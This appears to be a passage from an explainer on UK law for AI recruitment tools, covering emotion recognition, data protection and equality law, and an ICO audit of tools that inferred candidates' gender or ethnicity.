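The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans, so an employer may in principle use emotion recognition on candidates. The employer must still comply with data protection law, which treats biometric and ethnic data much as the EU's GDPR does, and with the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits indirect discrimination. Since February 2026, the UK has allowed fully automated decisions in more circumstances, but it still sets strict conditions for those that use sensitive data. If an embedding counts as sensitive data, the hotel chain would gain little from the change.

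The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, audited providers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names or other details in their applications, often without the candidates' knowledge. The ICO said that these guesses were not accurate enough for monitoring bias, and that providers should ask candidates for the information instead.

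The audits did not include tools that process biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews, so they can't be used to judge the hotel chain's product. The objections to guessing a candidate's gender or ethnicity would also apply to guesses made from faces, however accurate the classifier. A vendor that runs a gender or ethnicity classifier on UK candidates' videos to check for bias is still creating sensitive or personal data that the candidates never provided, when it could have asked them for it.
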